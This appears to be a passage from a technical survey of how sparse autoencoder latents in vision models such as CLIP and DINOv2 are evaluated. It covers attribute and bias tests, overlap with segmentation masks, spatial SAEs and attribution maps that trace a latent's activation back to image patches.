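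| RAF-DB (emotions) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Here textures score far higher than ImageNet objects, the reverse of ConceptScope's order, even though the SAEs were trained on ImageNet images. ImageNet has many categories that differ only in detail, such as dog breeds, and each covers about one image in a thousand. Caltech's categories are fewer and more distinct. Objects are therefore easier than textures when Caltech is compared with DTD, but not in general. How finely the labels divide things seems to matter at least as much as what kind of thing they describe.

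### Why textures and emotions lag behind

Choi and Lim attribute ConceptScope's lower scores for textures and emotions to CLIP. An SAE can only find what the model represents, and they expect that a model fine-tuned on textures or faces would give better latents. They did not test this, but comparing CLIP with DINOv2 gives it some support. For the TopK SAE, switching from CLIP to DINOv2 raises the texture score from 0.59 to 0.69 and lowers the emotion score from 0.52 to 0.40. BatchTopK, Matryoshka, MP-SAE and iSAE show the same pattern.

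One plausible reason is that CLIP learned from images with captions, which often mention that someone looks happy or angry but rarely that a surface is "stratified". DINOv2 learned from images alone, without any text describing the differences between faces that people care about. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the two models also had different training images and patch sizes.

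The choice of model only partly explains the texture scores. With the same TopK SAE on CLIP, using the best five latents instead of the best one raises the texture score from 0.48 to 0.59, about as much as switching to DINOv2, but raises the Caltech-256 object score only from 0.69 to 0.74. This suggests that SAEs are more likely to spread a texture word over several latents than an object word. "Bubbly", for example, covers foam, soap bubbles and bubble wrap, which look quite different. Part of the gain may also come from the classifier subtracting a latent that signals a different texture. The texture scores are also lower because DTD gives each picture only one key word.

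For emotions, the labels may be the bigger problem. In one of Choi and Lim's examples of a failed caption, a child peers out through a hole in a cardboard box, with wide eyes and visible teeth. RAF-DB labels the image as anger. LLaVA-NeXT described "surprise or shock", which counted as an error, but a person could easily have given the same answer. The SAE's training data may also be a cause, since it learned its dictionary from ImageNet, which was not collected to show facial expressions. Differences between expressions may have mattered little for reconstructing those images, so training may not have produced a separate latent for each expression. Training an SAE on photographs of faces would test this.

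### Faces and actions in other studies

*SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the "templates" that four face-recognition networks produce. A template is a short vector computed from a face and meant to identify the person, but it also carries information about beards, hats and hairstyles.

Todorov and colleagues had a classifier or a vision-language model rate every face for an attribute such as "wearing a baseball hat", so they did not need human labels for each attribute. They took the highest-rated faces as positive examples and the lowest-rated as negative ones. They ranked latents by selectivity, the share of positive examples that activate the latent minus the share of negative examples that do. They then discarded a latent if too few of its highest-activating images in the whole training set had the attribute, according to the same ratings.

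The first step resembles recall with a penalty for false alarms, and the second measures precision at the top of the activation range, so each can detect failures that the other misses. But the first step leaves out all the faces with middling ratings, which are the hard cases. Both steps also rely on machine-generated ratings of the attribute, so an error shared by all the ratings would go unnoticed. The method's advantage is that it can test any attribute that someone can describe in words, whereas CelebA has only 40. Todorov and colleagues report that it found concepts beyond the standard labels. They also changed templates along the latents' directions and measured the effect with a different set of text prompts from the one used to select the latents.

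The F1 of 0.78 for actions on Stanford 40 may partly measure how well latents detect the objects that go with the actions. The dataset consists of still photographs of people performing one of 40 actions, such as playing a guitar or riding a bike. Nearly every guitar in it is probably being played, so a latent for guitars would get a high score for "playing guitar". Pictures of guitars hanging on a wall would distinguish a latent for guitars from one for playing guitar, but the dataset has few of them.

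Video offers a more direct test, since many actions are defined by movement. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, found that ordinary TopK SAEs handle video poorly because the set of active latents changes abruptly from frame to frame, which reduced the correlation between successive frames by 36%. After they added a contrastive training objective, a classifier using the SAE's latents recognised actions 3.9 percentage points more accurately than one using the original activations. This shows that the latents together retain the information about actions, but not that any single latent represents an action. The new objective did, however, concentrate the classifier's evidence in a small number of latents.

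### Do machine-written names agree?

Choi and Lim also checked the names that GPT-4o had written for their latents. They gave LLaVA-NeXT the same prompt and five images per latent, with the inactive regions blacked out, and compared the two models' answers by the cosine similarity of their text embeddings. The average similarity was 0.754 with CLIP's text encoder and 0.862 with an OpenAI embedding model, which Choi and Lim call strong agreement.

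Their examples help to interpret these numbers:

| Name from GPT-4o | Name from LLaVA-NeXT | Similarity, OpenAI | Similarity, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| knitted fringe | textured | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| convertible cars | vehicles | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| red rooster | rooster | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| curtains | curtains | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average pair of names is thus about as similar as "vehicles" and "convertible cars". Those two names are compatible, but they imply very different sets of activating images. For example, a lorry should activate a latent named "vehicles" but not one named "convertible cars". Choi and Lim don't report how similar the names of two unrelated latents are, which would help because even "textured" and "knitted fringe" reach 0.81 with the OpenAI model.

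Agreement between two models also doesn't prove that a name fits the whole latent, because both models were given only the same five images and could make the same mistake.

### Using latents to find biases in datasets

ConceptScope's original purpose provides another test, in which attribute labels play no part in finding the latents. It needs only a dataset with class labels, and begins by separating the concepts that define a class from those that merely accompany it. For the 20 most active latents of a class, Choi and Lim mask the region where the latent is active and measure how CLIP's similarity to the class name changes:

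$$N = \text{average of } \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \text{ without the region})}, \qquad S = \text{average of } \frac{P(y \mid \text{only the region})}{P(y \mid x)} .$$

Here $x$ is an image of class $y$, and $P$ is the CLIP similarity. $N$ is high if the class is hard to recognise without the region, and $S$ is high if the region alone is enough to recognise it. For a latent called "freight train" and the class "freight car", the similarity was 0.25 for the full image, 0.20 without the region and 0.27 with only the region, so $N$ is 1.25 and $S$ is 1.08. Latents with a high average of $N$ and $S$ count as part of the class, and the rest count as context. A context latent counts as a bias if its strength in that class is more than one standard deviation above the average for context latents.

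The sorting again relies on CLIP, so CLIP's biases could affect it. Choi and Lim tested this by pasting 100 albatrosses onto ocean backgrounds and onto forest backgrounds. CLIP similarity to the word "albatross" was higher for the ocean versions (0.281 against 0.252). Even so, on either background, the average of $N$ and $S$ was at least 1.05 for the seabird latent and at most 0.88 for the ocean and forest latents. The method therefore correctly counted the ocean as context. The test covers only one class and one rival background, but it does address the relevant bias.

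For the main test, the researchers used datasets in which each class is known to appear often during training with a feature that doesn't define it. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, and in CelebA about 93% of the people with blond hair are women. NICO++ has six classes, each paired with a setting, such as mammals with rocks and birds with grass. In its three versions, 75%, 90% or 95% of a class's training images show that setting. In the test images, each setting appears equally often with each class. For each setting, the researchers took the ten test images that most strongly activated the bias latent and counted how many showed that setting.

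| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ (75%) | NICO++ (90%) | NICO++ (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 90% | 87% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| FACTS | 100% | 100% | 55% | 60.8% | 61% |
| ViG-Bias | 100% | 100% | 60% | 66.7% | 65% |
| ConceptScope | 100% | 100% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 74% |

Three methods get everything right on Waterbirds and CelebA, so they differ only on NICO++. Picking ten images at random would be right about 17% of the time there, because each setting makes up a sixth of the test images. ConceptScope is right 73% to 74% of the time, well above chance and 6 to 13 percentage points above the next best method.

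The three other methods train a classifier on the biased data and look for patterns in its mistakes. FACTS first trains the classifier to rely on the bias even more, and ViG-Bias adds heatmaps of the regions the classifier relies on. ConceptScope instead analyzes the training images themselves, which may be why its score hardly depends on how strong the bias is.

The perfect scores cover only the ten images that activate each latent most strongly, so they reveal little about its weaker activations. In the earlier test on all of Waterbirds' test images, the background latents had an average precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.77. The same latents can produce both results if they are very reliable at their strongest activations and make more mistakes at weaker ones. The strongest activations are enough for finding examples of a bias, but estimating how many images it affects requires the full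 range.

Choi and Lim also applied the method to datasets without bias labels. They report that necklaces in ImageNet often appear on mannequins and that the class "bridegroom" is associated with East Asian settings. In SUN397, pictures of ice skating rinks tend to come from New York City. They support these findings with example images but give no scores, because there were no labels to compare the findings with.

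They checked indirectly whether the latents matter to models other than CLIP. They divided ImageNet's validation images into four groups, according to whether the latents for the class and for its bias were more or less active than usual, and measured the accuracy of 34 other trained networks on each group. Accuracy was highest where both were more active and lowest where both were less active, so the latents pick up something about the images that other networks also respond to. That may not be the named concepts, because a small, blurred or half-hidden hippo would probably activate its latent weakly and be harder for any network to recognise.

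## Comparing concept activation maps with segmentation masks

A latent that picks out the images labelled "playing guitar" might be active on the guitar, on the player's hands or on the stage behind them. If someone has outlined the guitar, an evaluator can tell these cases apart by checking how much of the latent's activation map falls inside the outline.

### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues worked out the basic procedure in 2017, in Network Dissection, to interpret the units of convolutional networks. For each unit, they took these steps:

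1. Compute the unit's activation map for every image in Broden.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of all positions in all images exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image's mask by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly.
4. Mark the pixels above the threshold.
5. Compare the marked regions $M_k(x)$ of unit $k$ with the masks $L_c(x)$ of label $c$, adding up over all images $x$:

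$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A unit counted as a detector of its best label if this IoU exceeded 0.04. This cut-off is less lenient than it looks, because the strict threshold in step 2 limits the IoU to 0.05 for a label that covers a tenth of all pixels, and to 0.5 for one that covers 1%. It is much harder to reach for common labels than for rare ones.

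Their main finding was that single units are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions. They showed this by rotating a layer's activations, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contains the same information and is just as useful to a classifier, but fewer distinct labels had a detector as the rotation increased. This gave researchers a reason to think some directions in a network are special and worth searching for.

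### Scoring a map on a patch grid

The procedure for SAE latents is nearly the same, except that the map starts as one number per patch. Suppose an object covers 20 of the 256 patches in a 16 × 16 grid, and a latent is active on 30 patches, 16 of which lie on the object. The two regions together cover 20 + 30 − 16 = 34 patches, so the IoU is 16/34, or 0.47. Thirty patches picked at random would have an IoU of only about 0.05.

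The result depends on the threshold. If a higher threshold leaves 18 active patches, 14 of them on the object, the IoU rises to 14/24, or 0.58. AUPRC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and its chance level here is 20/256, or 0.08. If all 30 active patches had the same strength, the AUPRC would be 0.44. It would be higher if the strongest activations fell on the object.

The IoU also depends on how an evaluator averages over images. Bau and colleagues pooled the pixels across images, so their score mostly reflects performance on large regions. Suppose a latent perfectly covers 20,000 pixels of sky in one image and misses all 1,000 pixels of sky in another. Pooling gives an IoU of 0.95, while averaging the two images' IoUs gives 0.5.

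Small objects are harder to mark accurately because a map can't mark a region smaller than a patch. The table shows a latent's best possible result for a 10×10-pixel object under three assumptions. The patches are 14 pixels wide, and their edges stay sharp when the map is enlarged.

| Position of the object | Active patches | IoU in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| inside one patch | that patch | 0.51 |
| where four patches meet | all four | 0.13 |
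| where four patches meet | one of the four | 0.09 |

The latent correctly locates the object in all three cases. Smooth interpolation changes the numbers but can't add detail that the map lacks. If we instead shrink the mask to the patch grid, the result depends on how much of a patch the object must fill for the patch to count. If it must fill at least half, the object in the last two rows disappears from the mask, since it fills just 13% of each patch it touches. If a single pixel is enough, the object grows to nearly eight times its true area.

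The patch grid also lowers the best possible IoU for larger objects, though by less. A square object 56 pixels wide covers exactly 16 patches if it lines up with the grid. If it is off by half a patch in both directions, no choice of whole patches has an IoU above 0.68. A patch-level map therefore usually can't reach a perfect score, and a low score for bottles or lamps is weaker evidence against a latent than a low score for walls.

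### ConceptScope on ADE20K

Choi and Lim tested their CLIP latents on 2,000 validation images from ADE20K, which have masks for 150 classes. They scaled each latent's patch activations from 0 to 1, treated them as a coarse mask, and computed AUPRC over many thresholds. They matched one latent to each class on the training images, as in their whole-image test.

The average AUPRC was 0.399, with a standard deviation of 0.002 across four SAEs trained from different starting points. For comparison, attention maps from the two captioning models used in the whole-image test reached 0.302 (LLaVA-NeXT) and 0.098 (BLIP-2).

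All three results are probably far above chance. If each class is scored on the pixels of all images, the average chance level can't exceed 1/150, or about 0.007, because the classes' shares of the pixels add up to at most 1. The chance level would be higher if each class were scored only on images that contain it.

The attention baselines are weak. Attention weights describe which patches a layer draws information from, and the model wasn't trained to make them trace an object's outline. Choi and Lim took the highest value across each layer's attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention) and then averaged over all layers, which mixes layers that follow the object with layers that don't. They also used labelled masks to choose among thousands of latents but not among attention heads. A fairer comparison would also use the masks to pick the best head for each class.

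CLIP itself offers a stronger baseline. Several methods compare each patch's vector with the text of a class name and need no labelled masks. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) lists a mean IoU on ADE20K of 14.3% for MaskCLIP and 20.5% for CLIP-DINOiser, which smooths the patch vectors first. These results show that frozen CLIP vectors already contain a good deal of information about location, though the figures aren't comparable with an AUPRC of 0.399 because these methods must choose one class for every pixel. Choi and Lim included neither such a baseline nor a linear probe on the patches, so it is unclear how much SAE training contributed to the localisation.

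The latents did best on large regions such as lakes and worse on small objects, which Choi and Lim attribute to the 16 × 16 grid. In their bottle example, the latent still activated in the right place. Latent maps are faster to produce, because a single pass through the model gives maps for all latents, while the captioning models need a separate pass for each class.

### Removing and isolating a concept

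Choi and Lim use the maps as masks for computing necessity and sufficiency scores and did not aim for accurate outlines. They compute the scores on 128 training images per class and use them to sort the class's concepts into defining features and context. In pictures of freight cars, blanking out the railroad tracks or the graffiti barely changed the similarity, and keeping only those regions lowered it, so both counted as context.

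Errors in the maps affect these scores. If the map for a seabird latent misses the wing tips, they stay in the picture after the bird is "removed", and the bird seems less necessary than it is. If the map includes a ring of water around the bird, the water stays when the bird is "isolated", and the bird's score includes the water's effect. Blanking out a region can also leave a recognisable silhouette, although the coarse patches make this less likely.

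The check with pasted albatrosses gives some idea of how well the scores work despite this. The table shows the average of necessity and sufficiency.

| Background | Seabird latent | Ocean latent | Forest latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 1.05 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Forest | 1.15 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Two of the four background scores provide only a weak test. An ocean latent should have almost nothing to mask in a forest picture, so keeping only its region leaves a nearly blank image that looks little like an albatross. The informative score is the ocean latent's 0.83 when the background is an ocean, which is well below the seabird latent's 1.05.

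Choi and Lim also repeated the sorting with three versions of CLIP trained on different image collections. The three sortings agreed closely on which concepts were context, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.875 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The scores were less stable, with a standard deviation across versions of 0.110, not much less than the gap between the average defining concept (1.01) and the average context concept (0.87). The sorting can stay stable despite this because it compares each concept with its class average, so a shift that affects all of a class's concepts cancels out. However, all three versions were trained on images and captions, so a bias common to such data would not show up as disagreement.

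### Rediscovering ADE20K classes from DINOv3

Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar test with better baselines. They want to use SAEs to find patterns that scientists have not yet named, and reasoned that the method should first rediscover known ones. They ran ImageNet images through DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the patch activations. They used the ADE20K labels only for evaluation.

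Each image gives a 16 × 16 grid of patches. For every pair of latent and class, Stevens and colleagues fitted a classifier that predicts the class of a patch from that latent's strength alone. They kept the latent with the lowest loss on the training images and scored it on the validation images. They report three main measures:

- *Mean average precision* is the AUPRC averaged over the classes.
- *Purity* is the share of a latent's 16 most strongly activating patches that have the same label.
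- *Coverage* is the share of classes for which the chosen latent has an average precision of at least 0.3.

| Method | Active entries per patch | Reconstruction error | Mean average precision | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 1 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 3% |
| Principal component analysis | 256 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 8% |
| ReLU SAE | 64 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 42% |
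| Matryoshka SAE | 6.5 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 45% |

The SAEs have much higher average precision and coverage, and the SAE with the worst reconstruction matches the classes best. In a later version of the paper, a Matryoshka SAE with a TopK limit raised average precision to 0.39 and coverage to 58%.

Purity ranks the methods quite differently, and k-means scores almost the same as the best SAE. It is computed from only 16 patches, so a cluster that contains only one kind of window frame can have perfect purity while missing almost every window. Judging a latent by its top images has the same limitation at the image level.

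The comparison also disadvantages k-means, which assigns each patch to exactly one of 16,384 clusters. A class as varied as "person" must be spread over many clusters, so no single cluster can have high recall. Allowing a small set of clusters per class would show how much of the gap between k-means and the SAE comes from this. Still, a user who wants one entry per concept has good reason to prefer the SAE.

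The results depended heavily on the model and the layer. With the largest DINOv3 model tested, average precision rose from 0.08 at layer 14 to 0.32 at layer 24, the last one. Evidently most of what a patch's vector represents at the last layer still concerns the patch's own part of the picture, or at least the object it belongs to, even though self-attention has mixed information between patches at every layer and could have made the last layer's maps the blurriest. With Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text, average precision was only 0.11, compared with 0.39 for DINOv3 in the same set-up.

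Stevens and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of fish with masks for ten body parts, such as the head, the eye and the dorsal fin. Seven of the ten passed the coverage threshold. Parts that took up more patches had higher average precision. They take this as a warning for scientists looking for rare structures. That seems right, but the measure itself produces part of the pattern, because parts that take up more patches also have higher average precision by chance.

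### Maps with holes

Ordinary SAEs often produce patchy maps. Suppose a lawn covers 100 patches, and one latent is active on 60 of them and another on the remaining 40. Neither latent can have an IoU above 0.6 for "grass", even though together they cover the whole lawn.

Mencattini and colleagues blame this fragmentation on training an SAE on one patch at a time. The loss treats the latents of different patches as statistically independent, which they are not in real images. The researchers showed this for DINOv2 by predicting a patch's activation from other patches in the same image. Neighbouring patches were better predictors than the same number of patches drawn at random.

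Their alternative, the spatial SAE, splits each patch's latents into a smooth part $s_i$ and a local part $r_i$. The loss includes a penalty on differences between neighbouring smooth parts,

$$\sum_{i,j \text{ neighbours}} w_{ij}\,\lVert s_i - s_j \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between patches $i$ and $j$. If a grass latent has strength 1 on two neighbouring patches, this penalty is zero. If it has strength 1 on one and 0 on the other, the penalty is $w_{ij}$, so a hole in the map now has a cost. The local part has the opposite preference, for contrast between neighbours, so that it can represent edges and small objects. The encoder estimates $s_i$ from the neighbouring patches without looking at patch $i$ itself, and then uses $r_i$ to explain what is left over.

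For TopK SAEs on ADE20K, region coherence rose from 15.5 to 25.9 and normalised F1 rose from 57.5 to 65.4. Region coherence measures whether two patches in the same labelled segment have more similar latents than two equally distant patches in different segments. Matching the distances matters because nearby patches tend to be similar whether or not they share a segment.

The loss in reconstruction accuracy was greatest for fine detail. The share of variance explained was 0.11 higher with the ordinary SAE for patterns that change slowly across the image, and 0.37 higher for those that change quickly from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because they think concepts mostly appear in the slow patterns. That is plausible for lawns and ceilings, but less so for street lamps, cables or a bird's legs, which may be only one patch wide.

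A penalty on uneven maps predictably makes them more even, and smoother maps overlap better with large masks whether or not the latent represents grass any better. A simple control would be to blur the ordinary SAE's maps and score them again. If blurring closed most of the gap in scores, the new training would have achieved little more than smoothing.

An experiment on artificial activations with known concepts partly answers this objection. The spatial SAE recovered the activity of the true concepts better than the ordinary SAE in every matched comparison for three SAE types, and in 85% of comparisons for the fourth. Its F1 was up to 6.9 percentage points higher than that of an otherwise identical two-part model without the spatial penalties. The artificial data contained smooth and local parts much like those the method assumes, though the researchers deliberately generated them by a different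 process.

### Locality, consistency and impurity

A latent can overlap well with an object in one picture and be inactive in the next. Wittenmayer and colleagues use three measures, adapted from earlier work, to separate these aspects. They enlarge each latent's map to the size of the image and keep the strongest pixels that together make up 90% of its total activation. *Locality* is then

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{1}{|I_l|} \sum_{x \in I_l} \max_{c}\, \text{IoU}_{c,l}(x),$$

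where $L$ is the set of labels, $I_l$ is the set of images that contain label $l$, and $c$ runs over the latents. *Consistency* moves the maximum outside the average over images:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \max_{c}\, \frac{1}{|I_l^c|} \sum_{x \in I_l^c} \text{IoU}_{c,l}(x),$$

where $I_l^c$ contains every image in which either the latent or the label is present. An image with only one of the two counts as zero.

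Taking the maximum over latents before averaging over images can give a much higher score than taking it afterwards. Suppose three images show a dog's tail, and in each image a different one of three latents covers the tail with an IoU of 0.6 while the other two are inactive there. Locality is 0.6, because the best latent may change from image to image. Consistency is at most 0.2, because one latent has to represent the tail in all three images.

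*Impurity* measures how widely a latent's activation spreads over different labels within an image. It is the entropy of the shares $p_l$ of the activation that fall on each label,

$$-\sum_l p_l \log p_l ,$$

averaged over images and latents. With natural logarithms, it is 0 if all the activation lies on one label and 0.69 if it is split evenly between two.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, use the same measures to test their own design. They train one SAE on CLIP's patches and another on its vector for the whole image. A third component learns to predict each image-level latent from a small number of patch-level ones, such as "bird" from "wing", "head" and "tail". In the last stage of training, they adjust the patch-level SAE to improve these predictions.

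The table shows results for COCO-Stuff and PartImageNet, which has masks for object parts. Locality and consistency are percentages. SALF-CBM uses a fixed list of named concepts, and PatchSAE is an earlier SAE for CLIP patches.

| Method | Locality, parts | Locality, COCO-Stuff | Consistency, parts | Consistency, COCO-Stuff | Impurity, parts | Impurity, COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALF-CBM | 16.4 | 19.5 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
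| PatchSAE | 32.2 | 34.6 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| CFM | 44.3 | 44.5 | 15.3 | 13.1 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Local-global SAE | 49.1 | 50.7 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The local-global SAE is best on all six. An impurity of 0.41 corresponds to a latent with about 86% of its activation on one label and 14% on another. For CFM's 0.54, the split would be about 77% to 23%.

The low consistency scores are the most discouraging result. Even for the best method, a single latent has an average IoU of only about 0.2 with its label when the same latent is used for all images. Locality scores are much higher, largely because a new latent can be chosen for each image after the mask is known. With 8,192 latents, some map may well resemble the mask by chance, and neither paper reports the locality of an untrained SAE.

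Impurity has a different weakness. It treats everything outside the labelled regions as one more label, "background". In PartImageNet, a latent that is active only on grass or sky therefore gets a perfect score of 0. A method can look purer because more of its latents represent backgrounds.

The table also doesn't show that linking the two levels improved the maps. Benou and Riklin Raviv took the other methods' scores from Wittenmayer and colleagues, who trained CFM on a different image collection and a different layer of CLIP. The natural comparison would have been an ordinary SAE trained on the same patches as theirs but without the link. The results held up when they replaced CLIP with DINOv2, where consistency was a little higher, at 26.6% and 22.8%.

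For each part, they then found the latent whose map best matched the part's mask, set it to zero inside the mask, and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. For "snake body", the average fall was 16.7%. Suppressing the same latent outside the mask had much less effect, and suppressing ten random latents had almost none.

Both controls are easier to pass than they look. The researchers chose the latent because its activation lies mostly inside the mask, so there is little activation outside it to suppress. Only about 12 of the 8,192 latents are active on a typical patch, so most random latents are already at zero. Random latents that are active on the snake would be a better control. The predictions also come from a classifier that Benou and Riklin Raviv trained on the SAE's latents, so the experiment shows that this classifier uses the snake latent, but not that CLIP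 does.

### Reliance on the background

An activation map can match an object's outline exactly and still depend on what lies outside that outline. For example, a latent might activate on a deer only when there is vegetation around the animal. Its overlap with the deer masks would still be excellent in ordinary photographs, since these usually include vegetation.

*On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) tested for this problem in Net2Vec, a method that uses labelled masks to learn a weighted combination of a network's channels for each concept, which serves as its segmentation. The study replaced the backgrounds of test images and examined more than 50 concepts in seven networks. It found that the learned concepts frequently relied on the background. Some also did worse on road scenes, which is worrying because a driving system most needs to recognise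 an animal when it is on the road.

Net2Vec learns from masks, so its training directly rewards using any background that helps predict them. SAE training doesn't, but choosing a latent by its overlap with masks can favour the same shortcut. Some of Stevens and colleagues' baselines failed even more obviously. For example, the k-means cluster that best matched "person" was active on roads. Ordinary masks can reveal that sort of error because the activation is in the wrong place, but images with changed backgrounds are needed to detect a latent that is active in the right place only when the background is right.

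### Masks from a segmentation model

Outlining objects by hand is slow, but Meta's Segment Anything (SAM) can outline regions in almost any photograph. Using its masks would let evaluators test latents on far more images and on objects missing from ADE20K's list. However, a high overlap would then show agreement with another model rather than with people.

SAM doesn't label its masks, so someone still has to decide what each region shows. It also tends to segment things with clear edges. Choi and Lim note that an earlier concept-discovery method built on SAM finds regions such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes. A latent for rust or for military aircraft would have no mask of its own.

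Errors in machine-made masks also affect the scores. If the machine's mask of an object has an IoU of 0.8 with a careful human outline, a latent that matches the human outline perfectly will score only 0.8, while one that repeats the machine's mistake will score higher. This is most likely when the model used for evaluation is related to the one being evaluated. For example, Wittenmayer and colleagues report a score that needs no human masks. It measures whether a concept marks similar things across images, using DINOv2's feature space. CFM scores 0.465, and the two rival methods score about 0.30. But CFM smooths CLIP's patch vectors using similarities learned from DINO, an earlier model of the same family, which may give it an advantage.

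Naming the regions introduces further errors. Benou and Riklin Raviv name a latent by comparing its map with CLIP-DINOiser's maps of how well each image patch fits a word. To test this step separately from the quality of their SAE, they replaced the latent's map with human masks of 40 object parts, as if a perfect latent existed for each. The method chose from 51 names and named 18 of the 40 parts correctly. In eight cases it gave the name of the whole object, such as "car" for a side mirror. An older method that compares whole images got 15 right and named the whole object 11 times. Knowing where a concept is active therefore helped, but machine-made word maps still led the method to misname more than half of the parts, even with perfect outlines.

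Evaluators can measure how errors in machine-generated masks affect the scores by having people outline the concepts in a random sample of the same images, then scoring the latents against both sets of masks. If the ranking of latents or SAEs changes, the machine-generated masks aren't good enough for that comparison, even if they match the human outlines well on average.

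## Tracing a concept's activation back to the image

The overlap scores in the previous section use the patches where a latent is active. In a transformer, the evidence that activates the latent may be in another part of the image. To find it, researchers trace the latent's activation back to the input patches and show the result as an attribution map.

### How the activation and its evidence come apart

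In simplified form, a self-attention step changes the vector of patch $i$ to

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij} V x_j ,$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix and the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 over all patches $j$. Suppose patch $i$ shows bare floor and patch $j$ shows spilled pills. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is large, the floor's vector now carries information about the pills. An SAE that reads this vector in a later layer can therefore have a pill latent active at the floor's position, although the floor's own pixels had little to do with it.

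This seems to be what happens with the "Despair" latent from the first section. Han and colleagues report that it is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Someone comparing its activation map with masks for pills or faces would find little overlap and might discard it as meaningless. One plausible reason for the odd location is that a bare patch of floor contains little visual information, which leaves room in its vector for other information.

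Context can also matter when the activation is in a sensible place. Another of their latents looks like a detector for open mouths, but the attribution map shows that it also depends on the eyes and nose, so they call it "roaring face". Its activation map might match a mask for mouths quite well, but "mouth" would still be the wrong name.

The few mismatches that Han and colleagues found before layer 9 all involved latents of the class token, which have no activation map. In Kim and colleagues' follow-up, the attribution map for one such latent covers green areas throughout the scene, which suggests the name "green image". The images that activate the latent most would not have shown on their own what they have in common.

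### Working backwards from a latent

Han and colleagues call their method CaFE. It has four steps:

1. Run the image through the model and the SAE, and take the latent's activation $z_k$ as the number to explain.
2. Divide this number among the entries of the activation vector that the SAE encoder read.
3. Divide those amounts further, layer by layer, among the vectors in the layers below.
4. At the input, combine the amounts for each patch into one score.

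These scores make up the attribution map. The method leaves open how to compute them, and Han and colleagues tried four ways.

*Gradients* are the simplest method. The gradient of $z_k$ with respect to a pixel measures how much the activation would change if the pixel changed very slightly. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. But it describes only the effect of tiny changes to the image, not of larger ones such as removing the pills.

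*Integrated gradients* follow the latent along a path from a blank image $x'$ to the real image $x$. For each pixel $i$, one adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt .$$

The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the latent's activation on the real image and on the blank one. In practice, a sum over tens of steps approximates the integral, and each step requires its own backward pass.

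*Shapley values* come from game theory. If patches are added to a blank image one at a time, a patch's Shapley value is the average change in $z_k$ when that patch is added, over all possible orders. With 256 patches, there are far too many orders to try, so KernelSHAP, the version used in the study, estimates the values from a sample of partly blank images.

*Relevance propagation* starts with $R = z_k$ at the latent and passes it down. If a unit $j$ received inputs $a_i$ with weights $w_{ij}$, each input gets back a share in proportion to what it sent:

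$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

Each input gets relevance in proportion to its contribution, so an input that contributed 3 out of a total of 4 gets three quarters. This rule isn't enough for self-attention, which multiplies the patches' vectors by attention weights that also depend on the image. AttnLRP adds rules that split the relevance between the vectors and the weights, and it needs only one backward pass.

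A toy example shows how these methods can differ. Let $p$ and $f$ be the visible fractions of the pills and the frowning face. One latent, $z = \max(0,\, p + f - 1)$, is active only when both are visible. Another, $z = \min(1,\, p + f)$, is active when either is visible. When both are fully visible, each latent has an activation of 1.

| Method | Latent that needs both (pills, face) | Latent that needs only one (pills, face) |
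|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The first latent represents "pills and a frown", and the second represents "pills or a frown". The gradient misses the evidence for the second latent completely, because a slightly fainter face would make no difference while the pills are visible. Integrated gradients and Shapley values detect that evidence, but they give the same map for both latents. An attribution map can therefore suggest which parts of the image matter, but not how the latent combines them. Finding that out for "Despair" requires covering the pills and the face separately and measuring the activation each time.

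The fourth step of the method also involves choosing how to combine the numbers that propagation gives each patch, one for each entry of its vector. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two patches whose entries are (1, −1) and (0.4, 0.4). Adding the entries gives 0 and 0.8, so the second patch seems more important. Adding their absolute values gives 2 and 0.8, which reverses the order. For transformers, they take the square root of the summed squares, which also ranks the first patch higher. A map computed this way has no negative values, so it doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the activation.

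### Rebuilding the activation patch by patch

An insertion test checks whether the patches with the highest scores are enough to activate the latent. The evaluator starts with a blank image, adds the original patches from highest score to lowest, and measures the latent's activation after each one. A good ranking restores the activation early, which gives a large area under the activation curve.

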